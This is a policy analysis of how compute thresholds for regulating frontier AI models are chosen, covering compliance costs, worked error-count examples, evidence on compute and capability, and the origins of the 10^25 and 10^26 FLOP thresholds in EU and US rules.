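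The percentages look especially small because total investment includes buying all the chips and paying a year's wages, as if the developer would use the chips for only one model. The memo's justification is that cloud companies often couldn't supply enough chips for a training run of this size, so developers had to buy their own. According to European Commission guidance, training a model at 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, so compliance would be between 1% and 10% of that. It would be about 15% of Heim and Koessler's $7 million figure for renting the chips. The absolute figure of around €1 million is more useful than these percentages because B is an amount of money. With A at $50 million, it gives a cut-off probability of about 2%.

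There are larger cost estimates for the AI Act, but most cover its duties for AI *systems* used in areas such as hiring or policing, which don't depend on training compute. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which argues for automating compliance, cites estimates of up to 17% of a system's total cost, and up to €400,000. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reports a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to bring a high-risk system into compliance, plus $100,000 a year. It notes that the EU's code of practice gives no figure for models above 10^25 FLOP, only a statement that dealing with systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

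In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the US Commerce Department estimated that reporting under the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. It also estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models or computing clusters. The department gave no calculation for the 5,000 hours and had an interest in a low number, since it was proposing the rule. Trump revoked the order before the rule took effect.

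Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the 5,000 hours among 15 companies to get 333 hours each. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 each. He reports that three industry groups, whose members would have had to do the reporting, told the department the total was much too low. He also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and got estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concludes that officials tend to underestimate these costs. For this rule, though, one chatbot estimate was below the official figure and another was close to it. His better evidence is a 2018 review by Congress's auditors, which found both large overestimates and large underestimates in official paperwork figures.

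Rinehart also examines new Californian privacy rules, which would apply to up to 52,326 businesses and which the state's economists expected to cost about $3.4 billion in the first year. The federal reporting rule would have cost about $500,000 a year in total, at the $100 an hour those economists assumed for lawyers. Much of the difference comes from how few companies train models on this scale.

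AEI's *Why New York’s new AI legislation is problematic* uses the chatbot method to estimate that complying with the state's RAISE Act would take between 1,070 and 2,810 hours in the first year. The article opposes the law, and a chatbot's guess is weak evidence, but even the top of the range comes to only about $280,000 at the lawyers' rate. That is less than half a percent of the cost of a training run at 10^26 FLOP, which *SB 53 FAQs* puts in the high tens of millions of dollars.

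Nobody has a comparable estimate of A, but we can use the rule to calculate how much harm the duties would have to avert to justify their cost. Suppose a covered model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model does $100 million of expected harm. Duties costing $280,000 then break even if they reduce that harm by 2.8%. If the chance is only 1%, they have to reduce it by 28%, which is a lot to expect from a reporting requirement.

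These estimates all omit burdens that are harder to measure, such as delayed releases, the effort of protecting trade secrets in public documents, and caution about penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, so they may need staff permanently on call.

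### Small firms, busy regulators and growing duties

In The Future Society's figures, compliance costs less than twice as much at 10^26 FLOP as at 10^24, while the investment is 33 times larger. Compliance therefore takes up a share of investment about 19 times larger for the smaller project. The burden changes B if it makes a developer give up. Suppose a small firm abandons a harmless model worth $20 million to society because compliance costs $1 million. The false positive then costs $20 million rather than $1 million, and with A still at $50 million, the cut-off rises from 2% to 40%.

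At a threshold of 10^26 operations, few developers should struggle to pay for reporting for now, because anyone who can pay for the training can probably pay for the report. The Commerce Department described all the companies above its thresholds as "well-resourced technology companies". Lower thresholds are more likely to burden developers with less money, and Heim and Koessler expect cheaper computing to bring more startups and academics above any fixed threshold. Californian legislators added a revenue condition to SB 53 for this reason. ITIF points out that open-source projects don't fit traditional models of ownership, so it may be unclear who should report.

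Over-inclusion also uses up the regulator's attention, which is not counted in compliance estimates. Suppose an office can properly review 20 models a year. With a high threshold, it receives reports on 20 models, five of them dangerous, and reviews them all. With a lower threshold, it receives 100 reports, including eight on dangerous models. If it picks 20 of these at random, it will review an average of 1.6 dangerous models instead of five. If it starts with the largest models, it will still review the original five. A lower threshold is therefore much safer if the regulator has a sensible way to rank the reports.

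The Commerce Department's rule had little ranking of this kind. A company above the threshold would first email a list of its plans for the next six months, which takes little effort. But every company that reported a qualifying activity would then receive detailed questions about its security and safety tests, with 30 days to answer, whether or not anything in the email was worrying. For seven quarters after its last qualifying activity, it would also have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report. With 15 companies this was manageable. At a much lower threshold, every company reporting a qualifying activity would still have received the detailed questions, so the first step would have screened out few of them.

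The most serious problem for the filter argument is that duties can grow while the threshold stays the same. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California nearly required them too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, quotes the state's expert working group as saying that compute thresholds may work best as an initial filter "to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". The same document contains a proposal for annual outside audits from 2030 for every large developer above 10^26 operations, regardless of the screening results. The final law left out the audits.

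In New York, duties can expand without another vote in the legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, says the final Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. California's system is slower because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, it relies on recommendations to the legislature to update its definitions.

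If duties grow from $500,000 to $5 million per model and avert no more harm, the probability of being dangerous that justifies covering a model rises from 1% to 10%, and the rule should no longer cover models that fall between the two. Heavier duties may avert more harm, since an audit can catch a false report, but the legislator should redo the calculation each time the duties change. A company that expects duties to grow has a reason to oppose even a light rule. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of the increase, its expected cost is $1.4 million per model, nearly three times the official $500,000. A law that commits to reconsidering the threshold whenever the duties change would weaken this objection.

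### Harms too large to price

The example used a $10 billion disaster, but some people worry about much larger ones, such as an engineered pandemic. Harms are *heavy-tailed* when rare, extreme events account for much of the expected total. The average loss then depends mostly on events that nobody has observed. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the small chance of catastrophic warming could dominate any calculation about climate policy. The same reasoning supports a very low threshold for AI, because even a model that is unlikely to be dangerous could contribute to an enormous loss.

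The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, in addition to its 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. This adds $1 billion to the expected harm. If the duties also halve this added harm, A rises from $50 million to $550 million, and the cut-off for $5 million duties falls from 10% to 0.9%. If the chance of the $10 trillion harm is instead 1 in 1,000, the cut-off is about 0.1%.

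Sceptics reply that this can justify any threshold. Nobody can tell from evidence whether the chance is 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or zero, and the answer changes the cut-off by a factor of a hundred. Someone who wanted to regulate models a thousand times smaller could do it by assuming a slightly higher chance. The Californian committee describes a related disagreement. Critics of AI safety rules say there is too little evidence to justify them, while the *International AI Safety Report*, which the committee quotes, warns that waiting for more "could leave society unprepared". The report also concedes that early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective.

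The sceptics are right that an unmeasured probability shouldn't settle where the threshold is set, but ignoring extreme harms means setting their probability at zero, which is just as much a guess. Speculation can also inflate B, the other side of the calculation. According to the committee's analysis, a frontier model could help cure disease or design the next pandemic, and if a false positive might delay a cure, B has a heavy tail too.

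An argument based on the extreme case should estimate how much the duties would reduce its risk. The calculation above assumed that they halve the risk of a $10 trillion disaster. If they reduce it by only 0.1%, the extra benefit is $1 million, and the cut-off barely moves from 10%. Anyone who cites a pandemic to justify a low threshold should explain how a report or an evaluation would make one less likely. This is easier to do for duties that produce information early, such as testing a model for biological skills before release, than for a duty to publish a document after the model is in use.

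The dispute also matters less for some models than for others. If models near a proposed line have a 15% chance of being dangerous, they exceed the 10% cut-off even before extreme harms are considered, and considering those harms only strengthens the case for regulation. If they have a 2% chance, the decision depends entirely on how much weight the legislator gives to extreme harms.

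## Estimating the errors at each candidate line

A legislator who has chosen how to weigh over-inclusion against under-inclusion still has to find out how many errors of each kind a given threshold would produce. They could simply count these errors if they had a list of every model, its training compute and whether it is dangerous. Real lists have gaps in all three, so it is easier to start with an invented list where nothing is uncertain.

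### A worked example

Ten models have the following training compute, in units of 10^25 FLOP:

| Training compute | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous? | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose legislators are considering four thresholds. At 10^25 FLOP, the rule covers the seven models from 1.5 upwards. Three of them (1.5, 2 and 6) are harmless, so they are false positives. The rule misses the dangerous model at 0.9, which is a false negative. The table gives both counts for each threshold, along with the total cost in units of one false positive. The total cost is the number of false positives plus the cost ratio times the number of false negatives.

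| Line (FLOP) | False positives | False negatives | Cost at ratio 10 | Cost at ratio 1 | Cost at ratio 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10^25 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10^26 | 0 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 0.75 |

If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as burdening a harmless one, the best of the four lines is 5 × 10^24. If the two errors are equally bad, the best is 3 × 10^25. If missing a dangerous model is a quarter as bad as burdening a harmless one, the best is 10^26.

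The ratio can fall below one when the duties do little net good. If a report costs $500,000 and averts $625,000 of expected harm, a miss costs only the $125,000 difference, so the ratio is $125,000 to $500,000, or 1/4.

The legislator doesn't need to know the ratio precisely. The threshold of 5 × 10^24 has a weighted error of 4 whatever the ratio, and 3 × 10^25 has a weighted error of 1 plus the ratio, so the two tie at a ratio of 3. By the same method, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 tie at 1/2. Someone who thinks a miss is 5 times as bad as a needless burden and someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad should therefore both choose 5 × 10^24.

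The threshold of 10^25 isn't the best at any ratio. Raising it to 3 × 10^25 exempts the harmless models at 1.5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 and misses no additional dangerous ones, because none lies between the two thresholds. Other thresholds would do even better. A threshold of 7 × 10^24 would miss no dangerous models and burden three harmless ones instead of four. A threshold of 7 × 10^25 would burden no harmless models and miss two dangerous ones instead of three.

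Looking only at the covered models can also be misleading. At 10^26, the rule covers two models, both dangerous, so it makes no over-inclusion errors, but it misses three of the five dangerous models.

### How closely compute tracks capability

In the example, harmless and dangerous models overlap between 0.9 and 6, a range of less than sevenfold. Nobody has a list of real models reliably labeled as harmless or dangerous, so researchers usually compare training compute with scores on public tests to see how closely compute tracks capability.

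*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, compares models' benchmark scores with the estimated compute used to train them. Most models below 10^24 FLOP do little better than guessing on GPQA-diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Above that level, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, the gap between the European and American thresholds. On MATH-level-5 the rise is about 17 points, but individual models' scores vary much more around the trend.

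On both tests, newer models beat older ones that used the same compute. Epoch AI likewise finds that general capability correlates strongly with both release date and training compute. Newer models also tend to be larger, so a simple trend can overstate the effect of compute by including gains that came from better methods.

A study from MIT separates the two. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, the general-knowledge test:

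ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + release period + developer + remainder

The score is a fraction between 0 and 1, adjusted for lucky guesses. The remainder is whatever makes a model better or worse than others with the same developer, period and compute. According to the equation, a model that scores 30% would score about 49% if its developer had used ten times as much compute.

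Compute clearly matters, but it accounts for only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Among the major developers, it accounts for 45%. Nearly half of the variation across the full set falls into the remainder.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but this figure comes from a different calculation and doesn't show that compute is a far better proxy. They took the top scorer from the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the top scorer from the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and used the equation to divide each score into contributions. Compute contributed 77% of the first score and 88% of the second. This suggests that reaching the top took a great deal of compute. But other developers may have used a great deal of compute without reaching the top, and over-inclusion depends on how many did.

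The relationship also seems to flatten among large models. Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median and found that a tenfold increase in compute had less than half the effect in the upper group (0.47 instead of 1.10 in the equation). Each group had only 61 models, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the flattening matters because thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 apply to large models.

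Their most useful finding for a legislator is that, even after they allowed for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as a model at the 10th. Suppose a typical model needs 10^26 FLOP to acquire some dangerous ability, and efficiency varies by the same factor above and below the typical level. The most efficient tenth of models would then have the ability at 10^26 ÷ √41, or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while the least efficient tenth would still lack it at 10^26 × √41, or about 6.4 × 10^26. Harmless and dangerous models would overlap across a range of compute wider than the gap between the European and American thresholds.

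This calculation probably overstates the overlap somewhat, because the remainder also includes errors in the compute figures. But the spread was even larger for mathematics, at 186-fold, perhaps because some developers trained their models specifically for it. If so, developers may be able to do the same for biology or hacking, and a spread measured on general knowledge would then understate the spread in those areas.

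### Reasoning, distillation and computation at the time of use

Most of these results leave out the models that have most weakened the relationship. Denain had no compute estimates for many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, because their data didn't include the compute used for those steps. They report that adding these models makes progress at the frontier less dependent on training compute, though compute is still the largest factor.

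Developers make a reasoning model by further training an ordinary language model, mostly with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. In a joint post with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model OpenAI introduced in 2024. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA-diamond and 50% on MATH-level-5, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The additional training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4o. On Denain's trend, a 29-point gain on GPQA-diamond would take about 260 times as much training compute.

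The comparison is imperfect because Epoch is only guessing that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, and some of the gain comes from the extra compute o1 uses when it answers. In another example, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as the original training run.

Mathematics and science tests also make this kind of training look more effective than it is in general, because their questions have definite answers that training can reward. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch more cautiously estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut the compute for the initial training run roughly tenfold without losing performance, though it says the figure varies by benchmark. Even so, a tenfold saving could bring a model that would have crossed 10^26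 down to just above 10^25.

GPT-5 is probably an example. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. A threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5. According to Epoch analyst Josh You, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI had already found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

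GPT-5 was not unique. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, these models used less than 6 × 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them all, while one of 10^25 would have covered them.

Epoch expected this to be temporary. Developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every few months, and once reasoning training made up much of the total, increasing it further would require larger totals. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. California and the European Commission both count reinforcement learning, so heavy reasoning training also moves a model's official total towards their thresholds. But every operation counts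 equally towards that total, so a model with a large share of reasoning training may be more capable than another with the same total.

Distillation weakens the link differently, because the training of the large "teacher" model usually doesn't count towards the small "student" model's total. Epoch's joint post cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If the same held for a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the student's total would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the European threshold. DistilBERT was a small model with a narrow range of abilities, so this ratio may not carry over to frontier models. But large developers do use distillation. Meta, for example, trained its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models partly by distilling a much larger one.

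Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of its initial training budget, according to Epoch. The European rules count this compute, but the revoked American order did not. Neither approach accounts for the value of using a strong model to write the data, since a weak model could use as many operations to write worse data. Epoch adds that developers use a lot of compute on *reward models*, separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, and that current rules don't count it.

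A user can improve a model's performance without further training by letting it think for longer, having it try a problem many times, or connecting it to a web browser and other tools. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold could in this way become as powerful as models above it. But performance tends to level off as the computation used to run a model, called inference compute, increases, and a model of GPT-4's ability may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. Someone also has to pay for this computation each time, so a small criminal group might gain less from it than a government or a large company would.

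Inference makes errors especially hard to count, because the same model may be dangerous with one user but not another. Adding inference compute to the total wouldn't solve this, since the developer can't know in advance how much each user will use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, notes that the AI Act's threshold doesn't address inference. An evaluator can reduce the problem by testing a model with good tools and a large inference budget and labelling it by the result, though this helps only with models that someone evaluates.

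### Hooker's and Cohere's objections

The best-known critique of compute thresholds, Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), came out before any of these reasoning models. Hooker called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models.

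Her main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having less than 5% as many parameters. She also found that, on a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model with fewer. She attributes this to better data and to techniques applied after the main training run.

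These examples are weaker evidence against the thresholds than they seem. They compare parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of data. The models are also probably all below 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's formula, Falcon 180B would have needed more than 9 trillion training tokens to reach that level, and Llama-3 8B more than 200 trillion. A threshold of 10^25 would have excluded both models, which would be an error only if one of them was in the target class.

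Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. She points out that none of the policies included a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. When she wrote, no model in use met the American criterion.

Heim and Koessler replied soon afterwards that her essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy, but think the uncertainty is a reason to look at the largest models first, because models beyond the current frontier may have unforeseen dangerous abilities. Transformer makes the same argument and adds that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was fair in October 2024, but GPT-5 seems to have broken the pattern within a year. To account for o1, the article suggests counting the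 compute used for reinforcement learning and perhaps inference, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, though it calls this "a bit of a fudge".

Some of this disagreement is about the target class. Hooker is concerned with harms that models already cause, such as producing toxic text or leaking memorised private data. She notes that these harms get worse with scale but appear far below 10^25 FLOP. If they define the target, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP produces very many false negatives. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to catch models that could cause large-scale harm. They would address bias through rules on how people use AI, and privacy through duties on all general-purpose models.

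Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a briefing for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, describes the problem as one of false positives and false negatives. It adds that risk depends on a model's setting as well as its capability. On this account, judging risk by compute is like judging the danger of electricity by wattage, without asking whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

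The briefing also points out that multilingual models need more compute for every additional language, which can lead to over-inclusion. A developer could cross a threshold by adding Swahili and Bengali without making its model any more dangerous. The size of this effect is unclear because the briefing doesn't estimate how much compute a language takes.

Cohere has an interest in the outcome because thresholds could apply to its models. It also builds multilingual models, and its examples of small models that beat larger ones include two of its own, Command R+ and Aya 23. But the briefing also suggests considering a rule based on capability instead of compute, which might work against Cohere by covering efficient models like its own sooner. Readers can check most of the factual claims against public leaderboards.

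Evidence since 2024 has mostly supported Hooker's claim that compute sorts models poorly, especially the 41-fold spread and the two OpenAI comparisons. It gives less support to her conclusion that thresholds will fail. An initial filter that sorts poorly can still be useful if it is easy to run and few dangerous models fall below the line. Epoch's joint post documents the weakening link between compute and capabilities in detail, but still concludes that frontier capabilities will probably continue to appear among the models with the most compute. *Beyond Training* also accepts thresholds as a useful pre-screen at the training stage, but argues that they do not govern what happens afterwards. Hooker's critique applies most strongly to a high threshold with no other way to bring models under regulation, because nothing catches the efficient models that fall below it.

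### Uncertainty in the compute figures

All of this evidence relies on compute figures that are often outsiders' estimates. Many developers don't publish their totals, so researchers have to work from reported costs, chip counts or guesses about a model's size.

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of about eight. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, using parameter and data estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and elsewhere suggests that GPT-4.5 used slightly less training compute than Grok 4. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge substantial uncertainty in their figures, and they repeated their analysis without the 16 models whose data came from LifeArchitect.ai. Compute remained the main driver of progress at the frontier, but this second analysis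 left out some of the largest models.

Heim and Koessler play down measurement problems. They argue that the details of the method are not critical because the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. Near the threshold, though, even a small error can change the count.

In the ten-model example, 10^25 was never the best threshold because it missed the dangerous model at 9 × 10^24. Suppose this model actually used 15% more compute than its developer estimated, an error well within the 30% that the Commission accepts. The model would then be just above 10^25, so that threshold would miss no dangerous models and burden three harmless ones. If missing a dangerous model counts ten times as much as burdening a harmless one, the threshold's weighted error total would be 3, lower than that of any other candidate.

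Larger errors in the compute estimates can reverse the other choices. When the two kinds of error were equally bad, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 was better than 10^26 because it produced two errors instead of three. But if the dangerous models listed at 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 used three times as much compute as the list shows, 10^26 produces only one error and becomes the better threshold. Estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by much more than a factor of three. Before relying on an error count, a legislator should move the doubtful estimates up and down and check whether the same threshold is still best.

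The public data also omit some models. Epoch AI counts only notable models whose training compute it can estimate, and says that the true number above a low threshold such as 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times higher. Forecasts of how many models will cross a line, such as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), have the same problem. In discussing its capability index, Epoch AI also said that compute data are scarcer for closed models, particularly recent ones, and that it prioritizes evaluating frontier models. The public data are therefore weak on the compute of the newest closed models and on the capabilities of small models.

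A reporting duty fills these gaps only above the threshold, so the regulator will usually have better evidence about whether to raise it than whether to lower it.

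## Choosing the number, and why it is usually a power of ten

Counting errors rarely identifies a single best threshold, but a law needs one number. In the ten-model example, every threshold from 2 × 10^25 to just below 4 × 10^25 produces the same two errors, and uncertainty in the compute figures widens the range further. The two best-known thresholds, 10^26 in the United States and 10^25 in Europe, both date from late 2023. There is some evidence of what their drafters wanted them to do, but neither text explains why its number isn't three times higher or lower.

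### Where 10^26 came from

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The largest publicly known model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March. GPT-4 is usually estimated to have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the order's threshold of 10^26.

Heim wrote in April 2024 that the order's requirements were meant to capture future developments, and that no publicly known model had yet reached 10^26. One model did appear to exceed the separate 10^23 threshold for biological data. In September 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported that still no publicly available model met the 10^26 threshold, though some companies had probably started building one. According to the same article, the people who wrote these rules saw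 the number as an imperfect way to separate the best systems of the day from a more powerful next generation.

That purpose requires a number above GPT-4's total, but 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 would also have worked. The drafters presumably rounded the largest known model's compute up to the next power of ten, though the order doesn't confirm this.

California's Scott Wiener explained the choice of 10^26 in SB 1047 in a summer 2024 letter to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had attacked the bill. In the letter, which ABC News quotes, he called the threshold "a clear way to exclude" many models that current evidence showed could not cause critical harm. He wrote that developers had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that the bill would not cover those models.

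Wiener's argument is a sensible reason to exempt the models that people had tested. It is weaker for a later, untested model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which the bill would also have exempted. The argument supports a threshold just above the largest tested model, and raising it from there to 10^26 is rounding. Wiener also wrote the letter months after the White House had settled on the same figure, so we can't learn from it why Biden's officials chose 10^26.

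### How Europe moved from 10^26 to 10^25

The European threshold also started at 10^26 FLOP. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is a negotiating text that Spain circulated on 28 November 2023, while it held the presidency of the Council, where EU governments negotiate laws. It presumed that a general-purpose model had "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, and that a model had a significant impact on the European market once it was available to at least 10,000 registered business users. The text gives no reason for either number. The compute figure matches the one in the American order of four weeks earlier, so Spain may have borrowed it.

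According to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which cites the news outlet Euractiv, the negotiators had a compromise text with a threshold of 10^25 by 7 December. They had lowered the earlier number tenfold in nine days or less.

Politics doesn't easily explain the choice. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support the presidency's approach to these models. Those governments wanted lighter rules, so they are unlikely to have asked for a threshold that covered more models.

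The change brought existing models under the rule. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) wrote in a statement dated 9 December that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. He thought the threshold was still too high.

Officials have since explained the threshold's purpose but not how the number was calculated. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, the Commission said at a press conference after the deal that it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, and that nobody had written the rules with particular companies in mind. It left developers to determine whether their models were covered. Recital 111 of the Act describes compute as one of several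 approximations of capability and the number as an initial threshold.

The EU's stated purpose narrows the choice of number more than the American one does. The November text already defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold had to be one that some existing models had reached. To include GPT-4, it had to be below about 2 × 10^25. That figure was an outsider's estimate, so it made sense to leave some margin, and 10^25 leaves a factor of two. This reasoning is a reconstruction, and the negotiators may have had other reasons. It also doesn't explain why they didn't choose 5 × 10^24, which would have been closer to what Hacker wanted.

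### What the numbers meant in dollars

Few people have a sense of how large 10^25 operations is. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) converts both thresholds into the cost of the computing. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such rules cover.

Clark's main calculation assumes NVIDIA H100 chips that can run 2,000 trillion low-precision operations per second, are used at 40% of that speed, and cost $2 an hour. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so reaching 10^26 takes 34.7 million chip-hours, or $69.4 million. Clark multiplies this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware failures. He also gives a figure for the older A100 chip, assuming 60% utilisation and $0.80 an hour. The table extends that figure to 10^25 and applies the same 1.5 multiplier.

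| Chip | Allowance for failures | Cost at 10^25 FLOP | Cost at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | None | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| H100 | 50% | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| A100 | None | $11.9 million | $119 million |
| A100 | 50% | $18 million | $178 million |

Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run by March 2024, while many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French company Mistral had spent more than $10 million training its Mistral Large model. He therefore predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected.

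His evidence was thin. He acknowledged guessing Mistral's total, and spending $10 million doesn't prove that a company crossed 10^25 FLOP, since on A100s, with the allowance for failures, that sum would buy only a little over half as much compute. But his prediction has held up fairly well, at least for the number of models. Hacker had counted between one and four above the threshold, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. The number of companies may have grown more slowly, since one developer can release several large models.

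SB 1047 would have covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train. The cost condition would have kept the bill from reaching smaller firms as computing got cheaper.

With Clark's allowance for failures, 10^26 operations cost $104 million on H100s, so the compute and cost conditions almost coincided. Without that allowance, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would have been exempt. If the price of computing then halved, models trained with up to about 2.9 × 10^26 operations would be exempt. Under the cost test, the effective compute threshold rises automatically as chips get cheaper, whether or not the models below it are safe.

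The test could also treat models differently even if they used the same amount of compute. At 1.2 × 10^26 operations and without the allowance, a run costs about $83 million on H100s and $143 million on A100s. If the law counted what each developer paid, it would cover only the model trained on the older A100s. That makes sense if the aim is to spare firms with little money, but the price of the chips does not affect whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

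The cost test, like a higher threshold, could reduce false positives but not false negatives. SB 53 replaced it with the revenue condition for heavier duties, which protects small firms more directly.

### Two charges of arbitrariness

Critics who call these thresholds arbitrary may mean either that any sharp line treats nearly identical models differently or that nobody has justified the number chosen, and these two complaints need different answers.

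California's law covers a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP but not one trained with 9.9 × 10^25. The totals differ by 2%, which is less than the error in most compute estimates, and no one would expect the covered model to be noticeably more dangerous. Moving the threshold to 8 × 10^25 would only create the same problem for a different pair of models. Every bright-line rule has this defect. A voting age of 18, for example, treats people born a day apart differently. Research into teenagers' judgement might show that 16 or 20 was a better age, but it wouldn't remove the difference in treatment.

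A legislator can remove the sharp line only by replacing the rule with a standard, which brings uncertainty and disputes. Increasing duties in several steps makes each jump smaller but creates more jumps. A sharp line also gives developers a reason to stay just below it, and Cohere warns that they may work on gaming the threshold instead of reducing risk.

The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if 10^26 were the size of model needed to cure cancer. ABC News quotes this to illustrate the criticism that the threshold is arbitrary, but Horowitz could have asked the same thing about any number. The laws also don't forbid training such a model. His question matters only if the duties would seriously delay a cure, which would make a false positive more harmful.

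The complaint that nobody has justified the number is more serious, because a legislator could act on it. Hooker (2024) asks how the thresholds were chosen and whether a model's risk changes at a particular amount of compute. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigned for SB 1047, replied to critics in the ABC News article that compute is by general consensus the best measure available. He conceded that the thresholds don't capture exactly what their supporters want, but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing. This is a reasonable defence of measuring compute, but it doesn't justify 10^26 in particular, because it would apply equally to 10^24 or 10^28.

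Justifying a number doesn't require a sudden jump in risk, only a probability of danger that rises with compute. Suppose that models trained with 10^25 FLOP have a 2% chance of being dangerous and models trained with 10^26 have a 20% chance. Suppose also that equal multiplications of compute in between add equal amounts to the probability. The threshold belongs where this probability reaches the cut-off:

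| Cut-off probability | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 2.8 × 10^25 |
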